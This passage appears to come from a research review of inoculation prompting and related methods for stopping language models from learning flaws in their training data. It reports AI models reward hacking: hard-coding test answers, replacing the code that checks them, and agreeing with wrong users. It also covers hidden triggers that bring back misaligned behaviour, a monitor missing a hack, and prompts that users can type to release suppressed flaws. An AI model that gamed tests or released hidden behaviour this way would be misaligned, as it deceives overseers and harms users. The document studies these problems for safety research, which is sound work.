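A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

where π₀ gives the model's probabilities before training, y is the training answer to request x, Cₛ is a context that asks for the flaw, and C₀ is a neutral one. In the Spanish example, A is about 6.9. The loss under the new prompt is the ordinary loss minus A, so a prompt with a large A leaves little for training to do.

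An experiment with invented associations supports this account. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. Their wording hadn't changed, so the difference must come from what the prompts led the model to do.

The same idea might explain why inoculation reduces emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of examples to other subjects. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on answers that gamed a measure of success, and on odd tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broader misalignment in all three cases, even though the tastes in art aren't malicious.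 They suggest that the model still associates such answers with bad intentions.

The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, though, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not faulty code. A more specific prompt, which mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code, also prevented the wider misalignment, but a similar prompt that mentioned code but not errors did not. As in the control with classroom requests, the context had to account for the flaw.

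### Four tasks with useful lessons in bad examples

Wichers and colleagues tested whether models could still learn something useful from inoculated examples. In their coding task, every training solution used *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. If the visible test required the answer 3 for one input, the program might just return 3. Their inoculation prompts requested this behaviour, for example by asking for code that worked only on the test provided.

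They also measured how often each prompt produced the flaw before training and how well the same prompt worked as an inoculation. The table's last column gives the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Task | Model | Useful lesson | Flaw | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Mixtral Instruct | Writing Python | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
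| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating the reviewer's opinion | Higher ratings if the review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Solving the problem | Agreeing with the user | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | Qwen-2-7B base | Arguing persuasively | Insulting people | 0.69 |

Inoculation helped on all four tasks. In a further coding experiment with Qwen-2-7B base, two of the four prompts led the model to solve more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the hacks taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. On restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on misleading examples.

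In the task on greatest common divisors, the users in the training examples were always right, so a model could learn to agree with them without checking. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." protected against this far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." This difference is hard to predict from the wording, so developers need to test prompts.

The correlations suggest that we could do so with little compute by choosing the prompt that produces the flaw most often before training. But Wichers and colleagues included neutral and irrelevant instructions in the calculation, and these did badly on both measures. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, which are easier to tell apart than several relevant ones are to rank. In the task on greatest common divisors, three instructions produced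 a lot of agreement before training but didn't work very well as inoculations.

Some prompts worked as inoculations even though they didn't make the model hack before training. This was true of all the prompts used with Qwen-2-7B base. That model hadn't been through instruction tuning, so it may have begun to follow the prompts only as training went on. Showing Mixtral an example of a hack didn't make it hack either, but the example was still a good inoculation.

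### What the simple account leaves out

Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on any task when they trained models on clean data with prompts that requested the flaw. If the request only had to account for the flaw, it should have done harm, because a model that is asked for hacks but trained on solutions without them would learn to ignore its prompt. In a separate test of instruction-following, the model trained on clean Reddit data got worse, but the one trained on clean code did not.

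The original theory was that hacking no longer counts as disobedience once the user asks for it. In the discussion of the joint announcement of *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the researchers said they now suspect that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so fitting those examples does not require strengthening a "reward hacking persona". That would fit the results on clean data, and it resembles the account of emergent misalignment by Wang and colleagues, in which training strengthens a villain's voice.

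The two groups disagree about training sets that contain both good and bad examples. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each requested with a secret trigger phrase, with 6,000 secure ones requested without it. A prompt about an evil assistant did little to prevent the misalignment that the trigger set off. A prompt about an assistant that turns evil when it reads an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't name the trigger. A member of the team concluded that a prompt has to fit all the examples it accompanies. Wichers found the opposite when half the training examples were correct code and half were hacked. Adding a request for hacks to every prompt worked well on Qwen-2-7B with all three wordings he tried.

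A developer who can tell good examples from bad ones can add the request only to the bad ones. However, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing in clean examples raised misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 7% to 16%, because the contrast tied the flaw more closely to the prompt.

Part of the benefit may also come from training with any fixed prompt and then removing it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that reaches this conclusion. But irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" had much less effect in Wichers and colleagues' tests, so removing a fixed prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

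### Newer models and human insults

Africa and Holmes repeated three of Wichers and colleagues' tasks and added one on gaming a metric. Their models had 27 to 32 billion parameters, and they used Dymkiewicz and colleagues' version of inoculation, which adds clean examples. Each cell of the table gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then the result for inoculation. The first two rows are scores out of 100, and the others are percentages. Lower is better in every row.

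| Flaw without the inoculation prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | 78 → 17 | 81 → 18 | 44 → 31 |
| Harassment in Reddit replies | 25 → 18 | 23 → 20 | 9 → 20 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 96% → 5% | 99% → 5% | 87% → 6% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 30% → 18% | did not learn the flaw | 15% → 15% |

The fall in hard-coding is large, but some of it may come from the clean examples and not the prompt. The Reddit task is the most relevant to human demonstrations, because people wrote both the insults and the arguments. Here inoculation helped two models slightly and made the third worse. Fine-tuning also made the replies much less persuasive in every version, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model can learn persuasion from rude people without learning rudeness. Wichers and colleagues had better results on this task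 with their smaller model. Four of their five prompts reduced harassment more than a polite instruction at the time of use, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

Safety training can also interfere with inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that these prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. If so, the prompts account for little of the flaw. The best of ten rephrasings told the model to "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

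All of these prompts require knowing the flaw in advance, which is easy when researchers have planted it. With a large collection of forum posts, a developer would have to find the sentences that contain a superstition before prompting for one, and could then correct or delete those sentences instead.

### When the model writes its own examples

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so prompting it to reward hack also gives it more hacks to learn from. The prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes ways to fool the tests, then adds "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help developers find weaknesses in the training environment.

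Results with such prompts vary widely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can solve a Countdown puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Two Qwen models instructed to use the loophole cheated nearly every time during training, but almost stopped once the instruction was removed. On the coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the prompt. Without any countermeasure, the rate reached 50% when the prompt matched the one used in training.

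Azarbal and colleagues (2025) use different prompts for writing answers and for learning from them, a method they call *recontextualization*.

1. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, for example "Don't exploit mistakes in the tests".
2. The usual tests score its answers.
3. The developer swaps the prompt for one that permits misbehaviour, such as "You may exploit mistakes in the tests".
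4. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely under the new prompt.

The discouraging prompt should reduce the number of hacks in the training data. If a hack slips through, the permissive prompt helps explain it, as in inoculation prompting. Training on an honest answer under the permissive prompt teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. According to a summary by Wichers and colleagues, this approach can reduce reward hacking, but the summary isn't an independent check because Azarbal is also one of Wichers' co-authors.

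### Use in Anthropic's models

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied inoculation prompting to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use to train the models they release. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the role of inoculation prompting in training Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small group of customers. Anthropic checked the training tasks for loopholes beforehand and monitored the model's attempts during training. The prompts were a "backup mitigation", meant to stop any remaining bad behaviour from spreading into broader misalignment. The company rates the protection from its training process as moderately strong, but this rating covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much the prompts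 contributed. Some reward hacking still occurred, and Anthropic believes it reduced the direct effects but didn't eliminate them.

The inoculation prompts also interfered with monitoring. In a test on known reward hacks, Anthropic's monitor detected about 90% of them. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. A monitor that judges behaviour against the request won't flag anything the request allows, so a developer may need to give it the original prompt instead.

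### Describing the judge

Sometimes a developer can't list the flaws but knows that whoever judged the answers was biased or easy to fool. For such cases, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a description of the judge to each training prompt, then describing a better judge than any in the training data when the model is in use. While inoculation prompting tries to keep the flaw from appearing in ordinary use, this method teaches the model how answers vary with the judge, in the hope that the pattern will extend to a judge it has never encountered.

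In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues used political articles that a Claude model had written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the articles, each correctly labelled, and later asked it for an "UNBIASED" article. Another Claude model judged whether the fine-tuned model treated opposite sides of an issue evenly.

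| Training | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% |
| Biased articles without labels | 49.8% |
| Biased articles with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Biased articles with correct labels | 64.8% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit came from matching each article with its point of view and not just from a longer prompt. But correct labels recovered slightly less than half of the loss the biased articles caused.

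In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, correcting the user earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how suggestible the judge was. The prompt included the judge's suggestibility. After training, Harris and colleagues set the suggestibility in the prompt to 0%, a level that had never appeared in training.

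The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the improvement came from six of the nine training runs. The other three never overcame the model's original tendency to agree.

Some of the feedback here was also sound, because correcting the user earned more than agreeing whenever s was below 1. If s was spread evenly over its range, half of the examples came from a judge who preferred the truth. Without the label, they would cancel out the examples that rewarded flattery more, since agreeing with a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a label to separate good feedback from bad and to extend the pattern a little further. It doesn't test a case in which every judge rewarded the same mistake, as might happen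 if all of them believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

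## When a changed context leaves the flaw in the model

Suppose a developer trains a model on forum replies that are persuasive but rude, with a request for rudeness above each one. When she then prompts the model without that request, it answers politely. The model may not have learned to be rude at all, or it may have learned to be rude only when a prompt resembles the training prompt (a *conditional behaviour*). It may also have tied everything it learned to the training prompt, including how to persuade people, so that without that prompt it behaves much as it did before training.

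### How to tell these outcomes apart

A rudeness test under ordinary prompts gives a low score in all three cases, so the developer also has to measure persuasiveness and repeat both tests with the training prompt in place.

| What the model learned | Flaw, ordinary prompt | Flaw, training prompt | Good trait, ordinary prompt | Good trait, training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good trait only | Low | No higher than before training | Improved | Improved |
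| The good trait, plus the flaw for similar prompts | Low | Higher than before training | Improved | Improved |
| Both traits, but only for similar prompts | Low | Higher than before training | Not improved | Improved |

The comparison with the model before training matters because the training prompt includes a request for the flaw, and some models comply without any training. When Africa and Holmes asked the original Gemma-4-31B to hard-code test answers, it did so 97% of the time. The 80% rate after inoculation is therefore not evidence that training added a hidden flaw.

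Testing the exact training prompt isn't enough either, because other prompts can have the same effect.

### Prompts that bring the flaw back

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they then tried innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the model again gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

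Another of their experiments used 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The questions paired with those 90 answers all asked for the same unusual answer format. Models trained on this mixture without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, seven gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back, in up to 90% of answers for some models and none for others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had an effect. The models seem to have responded partly to the prompt's wording,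 not just its meaning.

But the choice of prompt matters a lot. One prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. It suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the name back.

The control that used classroom requests for insecure code has the same weakness in one model. GPT-4.1 trained on those requests gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

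Models can also learn conditional behaviour without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The contrast between good and bad recipes may have taught the model when to misbehave, but such a contrast isn't necessary. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained only on harmful examples still confined their misalignment to prompts with a trigger.

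### Seven experiments repeated with irrelevant prompts

If a model ties what it learns to its training prompt, a prompt unrelated to the flaw might suppress the flaw too. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two papers that introduced inoculation prompting. Their unrelated prompts included a fact about the rotation of Venus and "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York." They also tried thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompts, so that the model couldn't tie what it learned to one fixed sentence.

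The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts weaken a trait | Inoculation weakens the good trait too | Rephrasing restores some of the good trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
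| Gaming a measure of success | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hard-coding test answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the best cases, such as French with capital letters, rephrasing restored the good trait and left the bad one suppressed. More often, it partly restored both traits. With insecure code, it eliminated the benefit of inoculation.

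Models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default prompt were less misaligned when tested with another bland prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," than models that had the same prompt in training and testing. An experiment that changes the prompt between training and testing can therefore make any treatment look better than it is.

Riché and Warncke also point out that a prompt can succeed by preventing all learning. If the prompt asks for exactly what the examples contain, the model's loss is already low and training changes little, which doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn something from the examples. In the experiments on medical advice, insecure code and gaming, the "good trait" was the narrow bad behaviour itself, and the flaw was its spread to other subjects. Those three rows therefore provide little evidence about whether inoculation preserves a skill that anyone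 wants.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models were weaker than some of those in the original experiments. Riché and Warncke couldn't fully reproduce two of the experiments. In one, their untrained model was already about four times as persuasive as the original researchers had found, so training on the human replies made it less persuasive instead of more.

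They think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the flaw, but that an unknown part of the benefit comes from tying everything the model learns to the training prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts had little effect, perhaps because the team measured the flaw that the examples contained. Riché suggests that a fixed prompt first weakens behaviour that spreads indirectly from the examples, such as emergent misalignment.

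### Limits that the method's developers report

Besides knowing the flaw in advance, a developer may have to describe it in detail. One of Tan's co-authors trained models on realistic reward hacks, which looked like sincere attempts and came with plausible reasoning. A general request to reward hack did little to prevent wider misalignment. The prompt that worked was long and included an example. It was adapted from the instructions used to generate the hacks, and nobody has such instructions for flaws in human writing.

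Longer training may also weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments on reward hacking and toxic replies. They suspect that the training examples gradually override the model's original understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in data that teaches the model to follow instructions.

Wichers and colleagues also checked whether inoculated models had become more willing to misbehave on request, and two of the six had. When told to hack, the inoculated Qwen-2.5-7B base hacked more than a version trained without inoculation, and it complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. The inoculated model trained on Reddit replies, by contrast, wrote replies that were less harassing when asked to be mean. More obedience to harmful requests makes misuse easier, though the researchers think examples of refusals could offset it.

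### Asking for a flaw that isn't there

A request for a flaw labels an answer correctly only if the answer contains that flaw. Training a model on polite replies to requests for mean ones could teach it to ignore its prompts, which might explain the one drop in instruction-following that Wichers and colleagues found on clean data.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured the effect of labelling errors in both directions. They first replaced some flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. This did not, on average, make the flaw more common under ordinary prompts, but it did make the flaw less common under the inoculation prompt. With half the answers under that prompt clean, the model showed the flaw about half as strongly when asked for it.

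We would expect this from the training loss. As with the knuckle passages, if 70% of the answers that follow an inoculation prompt in training are flawed, the model should learn to produce the flaw about 70% of the time under that prompt.

The opposite error did much more harm. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired flawed answers with ordinary prompts, the flaw became substantially more common in ordinary use. A developer who isn't sure whether an example is flawed should therefore treat it as flawed. But these tests measured only whether models ignored one particular request, so they don't rule out a wider loss of obedience.

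### Reasoning written for a different instruction

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often refers to the instruction. If a developer changes the instruction and keeps the reasoning, the model can learn something from the reasoning that the final answer doesn't show.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using coding problems in which one test was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case.

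1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions, using a judge model and checks by hand.
3. They removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions with their original reasoning.

After fine-tuning, the model hacked more often, even though none of the solutions in its training data were hacks. It hacked almost as much as a model trained in the ordinary way only on hacks. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in place during training, the same honest solutions reduced hacking.

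The reasoning probably explains much of the difference. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests. In 32% the model stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. In some, it considered a special case before settling on an honest solution. Once the original instruction is removed, these passages show a model thinking about gaming the tests for no apparent reason.

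Another explanation is that models can pick up traits from text written by a copy of themselves, even if the text has no visible connection to the trait. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions, so this may have contributed. But it can't easily explain why other OpenAI models trained on the same solutions also hacked more without the instruction than with it. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

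Including reasoning in the training data can also help if it stays paired with the instruction that produced it. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on them with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the training data included Qwen's reasoning, and 6.3% were when the researchers removed it. The reasoning often gives DeepSeek a harmless explanation for the lie, which is that the user wants a wrong answer. In an earlier run, which used answers Qwen generated with reasoning turned off, the rate was 18.4%, so most of the drop to 3.1% came from something other than the reasoning text.

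Hindsight relabelling carries the same risk. Suppose an agent looking for a cup writes "This is only a mug, but it will do" and puts the mug on the fridge. Changing the goal to "put a mug on a fridge" makes the actions correct, but training on the example would also teach the agent to think of a mug as a poor substitute when somebody asks for one. The developer would need to rewrite the reasoning or mask it from the loss.

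Recontextualization could have a similar problem, because it moves answers from a prompt that forbids hacking to one that permits it. A model that hacks against instructions may first write that it knows it shouldn't. The new prompt's permission explains the hack, but the answer still shows a model doing something it believes is forbidden.

### Keeping some examples clean

Inoculating every example gives the model no practice at showing the good trait without the flaw. Dymkiewicz and colleagues fix this with *stratified inoculation prompting*. The developer finds a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean and pairs them with a wide variety of ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the flaw. Every other example gets the inoculation prompt. The model therefore learns to associate the flaw with a request for it, rather than with any prompt that uses similar words.

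In the main experiments, only 5% of the examples were clean, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They tested six pairs of traits, such as explaining historical context and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every experiment, the models showed the flaw less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the good trait. The gains remained when ordinary inoculation repeated the same clean examples equally often, so the varied prompts accounted for part of them.

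Inoculation makes flawed examples worth keeping when clean data are scarce. A model trained only on the small clean set learned much less of the good trait, and training it for longer often made its answers poor. But a model trained on 20 times as many distinct clean examples showed the flaw less than the stratified model did across the full range of ordinary prompts.

However, users can still bring out the flaw by asking for it. When Africa and Holmes tested the method on harmful advice and odd tastes in art, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after a user typed the inoculation prompt, excluding cases where the test wasn't informative. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose adding a secret password to the prompt and training the model to misbehave only if the password is correct. A developer could then remove the password from users' messages. This worked in their tests, but Africa and Holmes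 found that variants of the password could still bring the flaw back.

### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

A prompt can't account for a flaw that the model won't or can't yet show. *Inoculation Adapters* describes a workaround that uses *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove.

1. Train one adapter on examples that contain only the flaw.
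2. Attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on examples that contain both the flaw and the good trait.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

During the second step, the first adapter already makes the flaw likely, so training pushes the second adapter less towards it. In one experiment, every training answer was in French but encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Models trained this way learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though they never saw an ordinary French word in training. An inoculation prompt did not stop models from learning the cipher.

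Prompts that merely resembled a request for the flaw were also less likely to trigger it than they were after inoculation prompting. The basic method suppressed the flaw strongly but kept less of the good trait. Two variants that let training adjust the adapters' strength kept more of it, but they suppressed the flaw less and had more unexpected triggers. On average over nine experiments, this family of methods did better, although the margins of error are too wide to show by how much. In Africa and Holmes's test on sports advice, the basic adapter made two of three models less likely to show the flaw when asked for it, but it erased the good trait.

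### Prompts that nobody can type

Africa and Holmes's own solution is an inoculation prompt that users can't enter. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train its meaning on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the flaw and one without, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This token serves as the whole inoculation prompt for the flawed examples. Half of the training uses clean examples with ordinary prompts, as in stratified inoculation. The developer deletes the token before release.

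When a user typed the English request, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned advice about extreme sports 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but 0.1% after training with the invented word. In ordinary use, the two methods suppressed the flaw about equally well. Training with the invented word also preserved the good trait, giving historical background, in Qwen and Gemma, but OLMo gave it in only 15% to 49% of answers, depending on the task, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation.

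The results were less consistent for other flaws. Each cell of the table shows how much of the flaw appeared when a user asked for it, first after stratified inoculation and then after training with the invented word. Harassment is scored out of 100.

| Flaw on request | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on reward hacks | 15% → 2% | 8% → 3% | 4% → 0% |
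| Hard-coding test answers | 76% → 30% | 80% → 74% | 81% → 10% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 50% → 62% | did not learn the flaw | 33% → 27% |
| Harassment in Reddit replies | 25 → 50 | 25 → 54 | 26 → 41 |

Only the harassment row uses flaws written by people, and in that row the invented word did worse on all three models. Most models already produce harassment when asked in English to be mean, so hiding a different trigger doesn't help.

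The invented token hides the flaw without deleting it. When Africa and Holmes put the token back into a trained model, the reckless advice returned. Adding an untrained token wasn't enough to hide the flaw. If the token started as a copy of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the flaw back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did. Someone with access to the model's weights could also find a strange string of text that triggered the flaw, at least on Gemma and OLMo.

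*Gradient routing* is meant to delete the flaw from the model by routing what it learns from harmful examples into separate weights, which the developer then removes. In Africa and Holmes's tests, this usually left less of the flaw in ordinary use than training with the invented word did, but it also removed more of what the model should have kept. On sports advice, Gemma gave historical background in 13% of its answers after gradient routing and 89% after training with the invented word.

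### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

Some of the best results for inoculation come from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%. This may be because the model writes its training answers under the same prompt it learns from, so the prompt already accounts for them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with more wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after it trained on Qwen's. When it trained on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

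These figures concern how far the misalignment spreads, while *Steering RL Training*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, examines the hacking itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function checking its code. The model almost never used the loophole before training, and used it 79% of the time afterwards. With inoculation, the model hacked little in some training runs once the prompt was removed, but in others it learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt told the model to care only about passing the tests and explained the loophole, but it also reduced programming ability the most.

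Penalising hacks worked better when the researchers could detect them perfectly. It then reduced hacking to about zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without any loophole. Using a judge model that was right only about half the time still limited hacking, but clearly reduced programming ability. Each method had only three training runs, and the runs often differed widely.

*Countdown-Code* reports a similar trade-off. Inoculation and penalties both brought hacking below 20%, but the inoculated model got worse at solving the actual puzzles early in training and only partly recovered, while the penalised model kept improving. Removing hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout. Penalties and data filtering both depend on recognising a hack, so neither helps with hacks a developer can't detect.

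### When a hidden flaw is better than a general one

Defenders of inoculation can accept all this and still argue that a flaw confined to rare prompts is better than one that appears everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues partly agree. They think these methods may still be worth using, as long as developers don't assume that a model that passes standard tests is free of the flaw.

Whether the reply holds depends on how often triggers occur. Let q be the share of requests that contain one, t the rate of bad answers to those requests, and u the rate for all others. Then

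overall rate of bad answers = q × t + (1 − q) × u

In the Hitler experiment, t was close to 100% after inoculation and u was close to zero in most models, so the overall rate was roughly q. Without inoculation, the overall rate was 31%. Inoculation therefore lowered the overall rate if fewer than about 31% of the relevant requests contained a trigger, which seems very likely for an instruction about unexpected characters.

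The calculation looks worse if the trigger is part of ordinary work. A programming assistant receives code templates all day, so misalignment that appears only with code templates is not rare for its users. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a related problem when they took models that had learned to reward hack and gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. The models then behaved well in chat, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests of agents.

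People may also look for triggers on purpose. Someone who wants lock-picking instructions can type "Behave like a burglar" every time, which makes q equal to 1 for that person. This matters little if the original model would have given the instructions anyway, but a lot if it would have refused. Hiding the flaw behind a deleted token helps only while the developer controls the model's weights.

A developer may prefer to hide some abilities rather than delete them. Africa and Holmes give the example of knowledge about cyberattacks, which a company might want to withhold from the public but keep for trusted users.
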